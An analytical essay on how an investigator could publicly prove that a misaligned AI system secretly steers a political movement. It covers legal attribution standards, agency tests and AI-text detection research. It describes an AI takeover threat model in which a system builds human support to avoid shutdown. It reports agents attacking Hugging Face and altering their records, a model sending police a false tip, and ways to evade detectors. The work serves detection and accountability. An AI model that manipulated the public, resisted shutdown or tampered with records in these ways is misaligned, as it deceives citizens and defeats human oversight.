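# Proving to the public that an AI system directs a political movement

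## What would have to be proved, and to whom

Writers on AI risk have described how an AI system could gain power without attacking anyone, by helping to build a human political movement, or taking over an existing one, and secretly steering it. The system in these scenarios is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The movement's followers are real people who hold meetings, give money, stand for office and vote. Someone who suspected the AI's role would find it hard to prove, because most of the visible evidence would fit an ordinary movement equally well.

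Proving that an AI system directs a political movement requires an attribution, which is a reasoned finding, stated with a degree of confidence, about who or what is responsible for an activity. People who study influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them, routinely make attributions, normally to a person, a firm or a state. An investigator who attributed a movement to an AI system would also have to show that no human had told the system to direct it.

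### The scenario

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a post on the AI-safety forum LessWrong, describes one such scenario. It was online by November 2025 and its author has revised it since. The post supposes an AI system that understands people and institutions very well but cannot seize physical infrastructure, or cannot try without an unacceptable risk of being discovered and shut down. The system first builds public support by appealing to the near-religious devotion of fanatics, the middle class's interest in practical benefits, and the self-interest of those at the top. This support gives it legitimacy, which brings in institutions, which bring more support. In time, shutting the system down would mean attacking something that a large part of the public values, and few politicians would want to try. The system pursues its own aims more directly only once it has this human protection,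 which the post calls a cocoon.

The author calls the whole idea "very uncertain", and it depends on a long middle period in which AI can sway people but cannot yet overpower them. Some of the inputs are guesses. For example, the post cites no study for its estimate that perhaps 25 to 30 percent of the public switches readily to new fanatical beliefs.

In the post's story, the most devoted followers revere the AI, so its presence is hardly a secret, but its purpose is hidden. Better-informed supporters understand more of that purpose, and the message they receive includes a reason to hide what they know from the others. An investigator would face a harder case if the AI secretly set a movement's aims through proxies. A proxy is a human who acts for a hidden director, and is called witting or unwitting depending on whether they know this.

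One reader of the post objected that misaligned AI is not the only suspect, because an AI company might deliberately use its systems to win over the public. Someone replied, agreeing that a lab could simply tell a capable enough system to do this. The resulting movement might look identical to the public. Proof would therefore have to show whether the order came from the operator, the person or organisation that runs an AI system and gives it instructions. If it did, this is a political scandal with a culprit who can be prosecuted, but if nobody gave the order, prosecuting the operator may leave the AI system still directing the movement.

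### Why the finding has to be public

Suppose each of a party's thousand delegates receives a private letter containing sound evidence that an AI system has been choosing the leadership's aims. The evidence persuades all of them. But a delegate who protests alone will lose their seat, so each waits for a sign that others will protest too, and none comes because the letters were private. Now suppose instead that someone reads the same evidence aloud at the party congress. Each delegate then knows that the others have heard it too, so protesting may be sensible, even though they have learned no more about the AI than the letter would have told them.

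The congress has produced common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Secrecy protects a hidden director even after many people have discovered the director, because people who can resist only together have to know what they face and expect that others know it too.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how a series of small advances in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state, including influence through voting, without a sudden takeover. They conclude that humans would "not necessarily" notice and coordinate to stop it. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* reaches the same conclusion about its own scenario, because companies profit from systems that hold people's attention, democracies are reluctant to restrict speech and so shelter young movements, and a movement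 with many supporters is hard to oppose. Most of these are reasons people might do nothing even if they knew the facts, so proof would remove only one of the obstacles to resistance.

Early on, a proof that convinced a handful of people would be enough, since a single executive at the company that runs the system might be able to have it switched off. But an earlier version of *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* points out that the people best placed to switch it off may not want to, because they may be making money from it or may have come to sympathise with the movement. And if the model is open-weight, anyone can download it and run it privately, so no single company can shut it down. The number of people who must be convinced also grows with the movement. A company's safety team may be enough when there are a few hundred followers, but once the movement is a party with seats in parliament,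 the case has to persuade courts, legislators and a good part of the electorate, some of whom voted for it.

### Four meanings of proof

In the narrowest sense, a claim is proved when a competent investigator is convinced of it. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026 by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives an example close to the present problem. One of the two operations it covers ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, in Latin America. According to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian newspaper report that relays NBC News, the investigators found reports written with ChatGPT that discussed staff pay and hiring and firing decisions. From these they concluded that Russians probably controlled the centre, rather than working for it or observing it. The evidence came from provider logs, the records an AI company keeps of what its users asked and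 what its models answered or did.

Such findings are hedged. The one in the Russian case used the word "probably", and OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) says that another group of accounts "likely originated in China". The logs can also mislead. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russian operatives, writing to their superiors, sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. OpenAI's staff could check such boasts against the rest of the record. Outsiders see only what the company chooses to publish, so they may lack the evidence that justifiably convinced an investigator.

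A second sense of proof is a finding by an official body such as a court, an election authority or a parliamentary inquiry. Unlike journalists, many of these bodies can compel testimony and documents, and their findings can have legal consequences. But a finding requires officials to make it. Myers reports in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* that the Trump administration dismantled the government teams that had countered efforts to disrupt voting, while OpenAI and Anthropic staffed their own "war rooms" before the midterm elections of November 2026. US intelligence agencies still reported on foreign interference that year, but much of the monitoring has moved to the companies, and a company is a poor judge of whether its own model is running a political movement.

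Proof can also mean that most people believe the charge. People's beliefs follow evidence only loosely and can go further than it supports. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that China was probably behind covert posts on American data centres. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected the findings to feed claims by Republicans and supporters of AI that foreigners were meddling in the data-centre debate. In this way, a sound finding about some accounts can lead people to unfounded beliefs about everyone who shares those accounts' opinion. Some people may also have settled on an explanation before they see the evidence. Kyrylenko (2026), writing in the conservative magazine The New American, asks in the headline of *The “Rogue AI” Scare* whether reports of AI systems escaping control describe a threat, hype or a "new globalist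 push".

The fourth sense is common knowledge, which requires more than widespread belief. A large majority might believe the charge while each member of it supposes that most others do not, as with the delegates and their letters. An official announcement is not enough either. Everyone may know that a commission has published a finding, and know that everyone else knows, while half the country thinks the commission is lying. The publication is then common knowledge, but people still dispute whether the AI directed the movement.

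The four results can occur in any order, and any one can occur without the others. For example, the public can believe a charge that no investigator would endorse, and a government can keep a finding classified for years.

### The pessimistic argument

A person who thinks that public proof is out of reach can put the case like this:

1. The AI system acts on politics through human proxies, so the people who speak, sign and pay are human.
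2. Its influence is spread over many actors, each of whom sees only a small part.
3. The trails that lead back to it are deniable, because each has an innocent explanation.
4. Nobody can reliably tell AI-written text from human writing, so the movement's words do not give it away.
5. Opponents can dismiss anyone who makes the charge as a conspiracy theorist.
6. Therefore the attribution never becomes common knowledge.

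Operations run by humans give some support to the first three premises. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Social Research Center recruited local people who, on the available evidence, did its research in good faith, unaware that Russians were behind it. Much of what the centre published seems to have been their own original work. A reporter who interviewed them would have heard sincere denials, and a test for AI-written text would have found little. The operators reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and OpenAI did not name a specific organisation as responsible.

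When influence is spread out, investigators fail in a different way: they see the activity but cannot tell who is behind it. Cyabra, a company that monitors social media, studied about 274,000 posts and 168,000 accounts around six campaigns in the American midterms. It classified some 19,300 of the accounts as fake or coordinated but did not determine where the networks came from, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections*. A Cyabra vice president said real people were running some of the false profiles.

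Yet OpenAI did trace the operation behind the unwitting researchers in Latin America. The researchers' ignorance protected nobody, because the managers had left records elsewhere. Premises 1 and 2 can both hinder and help an investigation here, because each further proxy puts more distance between the director and the act but also adds a person who may keep a message, fall out with the leadership or start to wonder who pays the rent.

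The step from these premises to the conclusion is also weaker than it looks. According to premises 1 to 4, an investigator will struggle to become convinced, and according to premise 5, a convinced investigator will struggle to convince others. To show that proof will never come, the premises would have to cover every route to it, and every route would have to stay closed. They leave out a leak from inside the developer, a confession by a witting proxy, and logs that the AI system had no power to alter. The obstacles may also differ in how long they last. If an investigation fails because a company deleted its records after thirty days, a record-keeping law would change the outcome of the next one, but no law will help if it fails because two kinds of text have become statistically indistinguishable. The discussion below tests each premise separately to find out whether the obstacle it describes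 is temporary or lasting.

### The position in late 2026

The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, a summary of a New York Times investigation of September 2026, reports that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own with little prompting, have already run covert political accounts at every stage of a campaign. It also reports that investigators traced those campaigns to state-backed groups and private firms. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, writes that Iranian state propagandists have used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. This is closer to strategy than drafting posts is, but the propagandists asked for the doctrine and it served their purposes.

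Separate public evidence shows AI systems doing things that no operator asked for. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The White Rabbit Report's *The Hugging Face Incident*, which summarises the published investigations, roughly 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel, about 700 joined the attack, and investigators recovered more than 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face's own security team analysed over 17,000 events. So investigators can establish in public, and within weeks, that AI systems acted without authorisation. Conditions in this case were close to ideal, with a known operator, two independent sets of records, a victim that wanted answers and no human proxies. Even then, the agents tried to alter the records of what they had done, according to Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа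 тајна соба за разговор*, which cites the magazine Science Focus. In the same article, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, says that the outside investigators had only limited access to OpenAI's systems.

Other unauthorised acts by AI systems in 2026 came closer to public life. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* reports, alongside several break-ins, that an Anthropic model invented a homicide tip and sent it anonymously to the Philadelphia police. Sending one false message to a public body is far less than setting the aims of a movement.

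No public case known up to late November 2026 shows an AI system directing a political movement for ends of its own. How strongly this counts as evidence against such a movement depends on how hard people have looked and whether those who knew of one would speak up. In CNA's report on the midterms, *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, the political scientist Chong Ja Ian notes that some attempts at interference may have gone unnoticed and that targets have an incentive to keep quiet. Someone who accepts premises 1 to 5 would expect silence whether or not such a movement existed. Still, there is some reason to think the silence mostly reflects a lack of anything to find. CNA reports that the analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts active before the vote drew most of their attention from within their own circles. If covert campaigns planned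 by humans still have trouble finding an audience, an AI system is unlikely for now to have an undetected mass following. A small group with an AI adviser unknown to outsiders is much harder to rule out.

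## Defining the charge: when an AI system directs a movement

Someone who suspects that an AI system directs a movement may begin by saying that AI is behind it. In late 2026 that is true in some sense of many campaigns, because staff ask chatbots for slogans and speeches. But the accuser cannot prove the charge in the sense intended, because nobody has agreed what would count as proof. If a reporter finds chatbot drafts on the press officer's laptop, the accuser will feel vindicated and the movement will answer that every party works this way. If the reporter finds nothing, the accuser can say that the system hid the evidence. To make a provable charge, the accuser has to identify particular decisions and claim that the system made them.

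### A ladder of involvement

Take an imaginary tenants' party with forty local branches. An AI system could be involved in its work at any of five levels.

| Level | What the system does | In the tenants' party |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Writes texts that people ask for | A leaflet about a rent rise |
| Amplifying | Spreads texts through accounts it runs | Five hundred accounts share the leaflet |
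| Advising | Makes recommendations on which people decide | A memo on whether to back a candidate |
| Choosing tactics | Settles means and timing | The districts and date for a rent strike |
| Setting aims | Settles what the movement is for | Opposition to AI licensing replaces rent control as the main demand |

Direction means setting a movement's aims or main decisions, so it covers the last level and part of the one before. The date of a march is a detail, but whether to contest an election may be the most important decision a party makes in a year. A system that makes that decision is directing the party even if the members chose the party's aims. Evidence that a system drafted a movement's texts, however plentiful, does not establish that it directs the movement. Even the Iranian propagandists who had Claude draft their doctrine were using it as an adviser at most, since they could reject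 the draft.

Researchers usually grade AI influence campaigns by how much of the work runs without human supervision, not by whether an AI directs the movement. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a study of the risks for Africa, distinguishes four levels. At the first, people use AI to produce content. At the second, they run a coordinated set of invented personas. At the third, groups of AI agents adapt their messages and targets to the audience's reactions with less supervision. At the fourth, which the study treats as speculative, swarms also revise their own intermediate objectives. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and they expect mixed teams of humans and AI to come first.

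In *AI Propaganda Factories*, an article for King's College London, Olejnik (2025) describes a similar range from manual to fully automatic operation. In the manual mode, a person decides what to post and when, perhaps with AI help. In the semi-automatic mode, the model writes drafts, a program scores them, and a person selects from them. In the fully automatic mode, the system generates, scores, schedules and replies by itself, and measures what works so that it can improve. A human still sets its rules and objectives. Olejnik tested the components on a laptop with open-weight models.

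Autonomy and direction can therefore occur separately. Olejnik's automatic factory could post for months without anyone touching it and still do only what its owner wanted. A chatbot that acts only when someone types a question has almost no autonomy, but it may be setting a party's aims if the person typing is the party's leader and adopts every answer. An investigator who looks only for swarms of automated accounts would miss such a chatbot.

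### How much control the courts have required

International courts have dealt with a comparable problem, in which a state sponsors an armed group abroad and denies responsibility for what the group does. Under Article 8 of the rules on state responsibility, which the ICRC's *International Law Commission Report* reproduces, a group's conduct counts as the state's if the group acted on the state's instructions, under its direction, or under its control. The courts have disagreed about how much control Article 8 requires.

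The International Court of Justice set the stricter standard in 1986, in Nicaragua v. United States. It found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the FDN, one of the contra forces fighting Nicaragua's government. Edgar Chamorro, a former FDN leader, swore that the CIA had chosen or approved the members of its general staff. The Court still refused to attribute the contras' alleged killings and kidnappings to the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. Even a "preponderant or decisive" part in financing the contras, selecting their targets and planning their operations was not enough.

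Much of the Court's reasoning depended on the difference between being able to control a group and actually controlling it. For at least one period the contras could not have carried out their most important operations without American support, which gave the United States great potential power over them. The Court lacked evidence of how far the United States had used that power. Nicaragua's lawyers pointed out that a fresh supply of American money had preceded every contra offensive. The Court accepted that an offensive might have to wait for the money, but not that the United States had therefore planned it. Evidence that every campaign by the tenants' party follows a burst of activity on the general secretary's AI account is of the same kind. Even if the party cannot campaign without the system, the secretary may still be making the decisions.

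The looser standard comes from the 1999 Tadić appeal at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. IRMCT's *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, a digest of the tribunal's rulings by its successor body, sets it out. A state has "overall control" of an organised armed group if it funds or equips the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. The state need not choose each target or give specific orders. Under a later ruling in the same digest, the group may also choose its own tactics within a strategy it shares with the state. However, overall control applies only to hierarchical groups whose members normally obey their leader. For a lone individual or a group without military organisation, the tribunal required that the state had either given specific instructions for the act or publicly approved it afterwards.

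In 2007, in Bosnia and Herzegovina's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice kept the effective control test. It thought the tribunal could have tried individuals without going into questions of state responsibility. A dissenting judge preferred the overall control test where the state and the group share a criminal objective (International Court of Justice, 2007).

Suppose an AI system has written the tenants' party's two-year plan, decided which branches receive money and picked most of the candidates, while the general secretary passes its decisions off as her own. One weekend three branches begin a rent strike. The strike fits the plan, but nobody can find a message in which the system proposed it, chose the buildings or approved the date. Under the Tadić standard the system controls the party, and that control includes the strike, but under the Nicaragua standard the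 strike remains the branches' own act. The standards can also give different results when there is no hierarchy. If the system persuades one chat group of angry tenants to block a road on Friday, its specific instructions may tie it to the blockade, but they do not show who directs the wider movement.

The Nicaragua approach is more practical for a public accusation. Whether a system chose a candidate is a narrower question than overall control, and documents may answer it. Overall control requires a judgement on many elements together, and people who weigh them differently can argue endlessly. The drawback of the Nicaragua approach is that a system that sets the strategy and leaves the rest to others would escape the charge. An accuser can avoid most of this problem by including the adoption of the two-year plan among the decisions to be proved and leaving out the rent strike.

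Neither standard transfers exactly, because the courts were deciding whether a state was liable for crimes, and an AI system is not a state or, at present, a legal person. The dissenting judge saw a shared purpose as a reason to accept a looser test, but if the tenants already shared the system's goal, their own wishes may be enough to explain what they did.

Influence short of control can still support a lesser charge. The International Court of Justice (2007) did not attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia, but it held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide. The court found that Serbia's leaders had exceptional influence over the Bosnian Serb forces, could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk, and did nothing. An American general testified that when Slobodan Milošević was asked how he could have allowed the killings, he replied that he had warned the Bosnian Serb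 commander, who "didn't listen to me". Milošević denied saying this. By analogy, someone who cannot prove that an AI system directed a party might still show that the company running the system knew of a serious risk, could have intervened, and left the system running.

### The counterfactual test

The control standards work best when the system gives orders that an investigator can find. There may be none if the members sincerely favour whatever the system recommends. The investigator can then ask whether the movement, with the same members, money and rivals, would have taken a correspondingly different course if the system had had a different aim. If the tenants' party would have campaigned for rent control whatever the system's aim, the system was not directing it, even if it wrote many memos.

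The movement's change of course has to match a change in the AI system's aim. If a party collapses when its AI system goes offline, that shows only that the party needed the system, not that the system directed it. In the Nicaraguan case, authorisation for American military aid lapsed after 1 October 1984 and the contras fought on. This suggested that they did not depend completely on the aid, but it could not show who had devised their earlier strategy. A reversal of instructions is more informative. According to Chamorro, the CIA told the FDN in 1983 not to destroy farms and crops, and in 1984 told it the opposite. If the fighters had spared the crops in 1983 and burned them in 1984, with little else changed, that would have been good evidence of direction. A model update could provide a similar natural experiment if the new version gave different advice and the party's line moved the same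 way within weeks.

A movement can also follow something that has no aim. A leader who plans by horoscope would act differently if the newspaper printed different horoscopes, but the newspaper has no goal for the movement. So the investigator must also show that the system gives its advice in order to bring about some outcome.

Roughly, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts as an agent any system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75 percent of the time.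 If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it heads left, 0.30. If the experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this, the two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese starts heading left. The switch is evidence that it had been going right to get the cheese.

An investigator with access to the party's AI system could try something similar. Suppose the suspected aim is to prevent a law that would license AI systems, and the system has advised the party to leave a housing coalition. The investigator gives copies of the system two sets of committee papers. Leaving the coalition is equally good for tenants in both sets, but it makes the licensing law less likely in the first and more likely in the second. If the system advises leaving in the first case and staying in the second,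 it is responding to the effect on licensing, which nobody asked it to consider. A system that recognised the experiment might behave differently, so a negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one.

The result also depends on where the investigator draws the boundary of the system. Kenton and colleagues note that a thermostat does not adapt if someone converts the heater into a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the learned policy is frozen once training ends. A chatbot's parameters are normally frozen in use too, but it can read in plain language that the consequences of its advice have changed, so it may pass a test of adaptation that a thermostat fails. If its advice stays slanted regardless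 of the consequences, the slant may have come from training, and the investigator should look at the developer.

Direction usually has limits. The tenants might accept almost any housing policy from the system but revolt if the party sided with landlords. Human leaders also have such limits, so the accuser should rely on decisions that could have gone either way.

### Hard cases

If thirty organisers separately ask the same chatbot how to oppose a rent rise, it may tell them all to march on the first Saturday of the month, and thirty marches on one day will look centrally planned to an outsider. The movement's course does depend on the chatbot, since a model with different training might have suggested petitions. But if a stranger with no link to the movement gets the same answer, the chatbot is probably functioning like a popular handbook. It would be more suspicious if the chatbot gave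 organisers different advice that fitted together, such as telling one branch to hold back while another acted, when neither organiser had mentioned the other. Identical advice does not entirely clear the system, because copies of a misaligned model might give everyone the same slanted advice. The accuser would then have to show that the slant served some aim at the users' expense.

A leader who freely follows AI advice is a different problem, because she could refuse it at any time. Accepting all 200 of the system's recommendations shows little if she would have made the same choices alone. Cases where the advice went against a preference she had already expressed are more useful. If there were ten of these and she gave way in nine, the system was probably making the decisions. She had the power to refuse but seldom used it, as the United States seldom used its power over the contras. She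 may still have had good reasons to give way. If she knows and shares the system's aims and trusts its judgement, she has delegated her decisions, perhaps unwisely. If the system has given her false reasons for its advice, she is an unwitting proxy. The charge of secret direction therefore requires concealment as well as control.

Denmark's Synthetic Party, which an artists' collective founded in 2022 with a chatbot called Leader Lars as its figurehead, openly advertises the AI's role. This is weak evidence that the AI directs the party, because people built the chatbot, speak to the press for the party and can replace its leader whenever they like. If Leader Lars demanded something the founders disliked and they declined to publish it, the founders would be directing the party. A party could also be open about being led by an AI but still misunderstand the AI's purpose, as the most devoted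 followers do in *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*.

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes what is probably the nearest real example of AI systems drawing people into a cause. Lopez read through hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit. From early April 2025, users reported that they had "awakened" a persona in ChatGPT, usually in GPT-4o. Many then posted its manifestos, set up forums for a quasi-religious ideology of spirals, and campaigned for AI rights. They also circulated "seeds", prompts that bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and "spores", which store a particular persona so that it can be revived. By the summer some accounts were posting almost nothing but AI-written text. Lopez judged that the personas had initiated these projects, which were out of character for most of the users.

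If this is right, the personas had gone well beyond drafting. It is much less clear whether they were pursuing an aim. Lopez considers several explanations, including a deliberate attempt at takeover, and thinks the most likely is that the personas spread mainly because those that happened to encourage spreading left more copies. In that case, no persona would need to adapt its advice to the consequences, although the process that selects among personas might. One commenter suggested more simply that users who believed a sentient being needed help would naturally post on its behalf. These users could be sincere and still be directed, as unwitting proxies are, but their belief explains much of the behaviour without a director.

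It is also hard to say which system to accuse. The personas arose in separate conversations and sometimes moved to other companies' models, so their common themes could have the same innocent origin as the thirty marches. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, activity in the communities fell noticeably, which is evidence that they depended on the model. Within days, a campaign by users had brought it back, and Lopez suspects that this success was more than luck. Showing that GPT-4o directed the campaign would require conversations in which it proposed the campaign to users who had not thought of it, and Lopez produces none. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, notes that the discussion had been mostly descriptive and asks what the comparison with parasites predicts.

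### A model charge sheet

An accuser should answer that kind of question before the evidence comes in. For the tenants' party, a usable charge might look like this.

| Item | What the accuser claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The AI assistant on the general secretary's account, including its saved memory | Account records show that she used another system, or none |
| Period | 1 March to 30 September | Minutes show that the party had adopted its new course by February |
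| Decisions | To adopt the two-year plan, to leave the housing coalition, and to make opposition to AI licensing the main demand | Messages show that the committee had already decided and wanted only supporting arguments |
| Channel | The secretary gave the system committee papers and circulated its replies as her own memos | The memos predate the replies, or recommend something else |
| Hidden aim | The system sought to prevent AI licensing and gave the secretary other reasons | Someone had instructed it to oppose licensing, or its advice does not vary with the effect on licensing |

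The entry on instructions matters most for separating a misaligned system from an operator's tool, and excluding a human operator takes separate evidence. An accuser will be most tempted to argue from a pattern when trying to prove the hidden aim, by pointing out that everything the party did suited an AI system aiming to prevent regulation. Bosnia and Herzegovina argued this way for genocidal intent, citing atrocities across many communities over a long period. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the Court would accept a pattern of conduct as proof only if it could point to nothing except that intent. It required "fully conclusive" evidence for attribution as well as for the crime. A newspaper or a party congress need not demand as much, but the pattern alone would be weak evidence by any standard because many ordinary people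 also oppose AI licensing.

Some refutations would defeat the whole charge and others only part of it. If the memos turn out to predate the system's replies, the alleged channel is disproved and the accuser has no case left on those decisions. If the committee had already resolved to leave the coalition, the claim about that decision fails, but the claims about the plan and the licensing demand can still stand. If the provider has deleted the logs, the charge is unproved unless the accuser can show who had them deleted and why. Treating every missing record as a sign of the system's cunning would make the charge unfalsifiable.

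The accuser should also date the charge sheet and give a copy to someone independent before asking for the records. Otherwise, an accuser who fails to show that the system set the party's aims can switch to claiming that it helped write the leaflets, without admitting the change.

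## Showing that a movement's words were written by AI

Someone accusing the tenants' party cannot see the general secretary's AI account, but anyone can test the party's public leaflets, speeches and posts for signs of AI authorship. As of late 2026, premise 4 of the pessimistic argument, that nobody can reliably tell AI-written text from human writing, is too strong for long, undisguised English text, though it was a reasonable reading of the research in 2023. People who want to hide AI writing still have ways to do it. The accuser's larger difficulty is that the words of many innocent parties would test positive too.

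### Software detectors

A detector gives each text a score and labels it AI-written if the score passes a threshold. GPTZero, a commercial detector, relies on how surprising the word choices are and how much that varies across the text. Its competitor Pangram is a neural network that learned to tell AI writing from human writing using examples. Both have a false positive rate, the share of human-written texts they wrongly flag, and a miss rate, the share of AI-written texts they fail to flag. A stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the miss rate.

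*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and on matching passages written by four AI models. Pangram did best, flagging less than 1 percent of the human passages in every genre and missing at most 2 percent of the AI passages for any combination of genre and model. GPTZero's false positive rate reached 2.4 percent on Amazon reviews. The open-source detector, trained on the output of a much older model, flagged between 31 and 78 percent of the human passages, depending on the genre, so an accuser using a tool like it could wrongly attribute a human-written manifesto to AI.

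Pangram's low false positive rate has held up on larger samples. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), it flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period that should contain almost no AI writing.

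These rates depend on which verdicts count as flags, because some detectors can also return "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on admissions essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero made few errors when only a clear "AI" verdict counted, but its false positive rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts also counted. An accuser should therefore decide which verdicts count before running the test.

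General-purpose chatbots can now detect AI writing too. In May 2026, critics mocked the literary magazine Granta for asking Claude whether AI had written a story that went on to win a prize. By November, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) had provided evidence that the method works with the newest models. In a pool of some 36,000 documents from 24 public datasets, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the detector Pangram each caught 97 percent of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English documents by people, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none. Pangram's false positive rate was also close to zero on the scientific abstracts and the web pages. One of the study's authors works for Pangram's maker. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged whether a person or an AI wrote the prose with 55 percent accuracy,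 while the best model of late 2026 reached 94 percent.

### Practised readers

Some people can detect AI-written text as well as the best software. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), readers judged 300 English non-fiction articles, half of them AI-written under the same headlines as the human ones. Five readers who often used AI models for writing got no training or feedback, yet their majority verdict was wrong on only one article. Four others, who rarely or never used AI for writing, did little better than chance on a first batch of 60. They labelled 57 percent of the AI articles and about 52 percent of the human ones as AI-written, but still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average.

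The practised readers noticed favourite words such as "crucial", formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. They could also explain their verdicts, which matters if the accuser must persuade a party congress that has no reason to trust a private company's score. But relying on a single reader is risky. One of the five missed every AI article in a batch that the experimenters had disguised, although the majority verdict was correct for all of them. The articles were also much longer than most political posts, and Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media.

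### Where detection still fails

A system that ghostwrites for the general secretary would have years of her speeches to imitate. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested whether the versions of AI-text detectors available in June 2026 could catch this kind of imitation. It gave each of three AI models five passages by a known writer and asked for a new piece in the same style. The detectors caught nearly all the text the models wrote from a plain prompt, but missed 10 to 18 percent of the imitations.

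Another disguise is a "humaniser", a program that rewrites AI text to look human. Studies disagree on how well humanisers work. Jabarian and Imas found that one called StealthGPT barely affected Pangram, but made GPTZero miss about half of the AI passages or more. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that detectors caught fewer than 4 percent of AI-rewritten abstracts after humanising. The studies covered different kinds of text a year apart, so neither settles how often detectors would catch a party's humanised leaflets.

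The table gives the share of AI text that Pangram missed under different conditions. The studies used several versions of Pangram, so small differences between rows mean little.

| AI-written text | Share missed | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday English passages, undisguised | 0 to 2% | Jabarian and Imas |
| Snippets under 50 words | 0 to 22% | Jabarian and Imas |
| Imitations of a known writer | 10% overall, 25% in scientific writing | Epoch AI |
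| Texts in languages other than English | 29% | *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* |
| Abstracts that an AI rewrote | 26.5 to 45.2%, depending on the field | *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* |
| Abstracts after a humaniser | Over 96% | *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* |

The 22 percent figure for snippets comes from very few examples, but Pangram's false positive rate was also highest for short posts, at 2.5 percent for restaurant reviews.

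The opposite problem is that detectors can flag human writing that an AI has only lightly edited. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged between 64 and 80 percent of human-written abstracts after an AI had made small improvements to them. A flag on a party newsletter may therefore mean only that a volunteer asked a chatbot to tidy the grammar.

The accuser also has to name the system. Desai and colleagues asked five AI models which company's model had written a text. The best three correctly identified texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about 98 percent of the time or more. For eight other companies, including the makers of the leading open-weight models, the best score was 35 percent. The same three models attributed nearly all texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Anthropic's Claude, possibly because the Chinese developers had trained their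 models on Claude's output. An accuser who relied on such an attribution could name the wrong system and ask Anthropic for logs that never existed.

### Whether detection must get harder

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argued that detection would become harder as models improved, however good the detectors were. Their argument starts from the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing. For any set of texts, such as all those that contain the word "crucial", a machine's text has some probability of belonging to the set, and so does a person's. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all possible sets. It is 0 if machines and people produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

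A detector picks out a set of texts to flag, so the share of AI texts it catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2 and the accuser will accept 1 percent false positives, no detector can catch more than 21 percent of AI texts. A common overall measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Averaging the limit over all false positive rates gives

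AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

so with TV at 0.2 the best possible detector reaches 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

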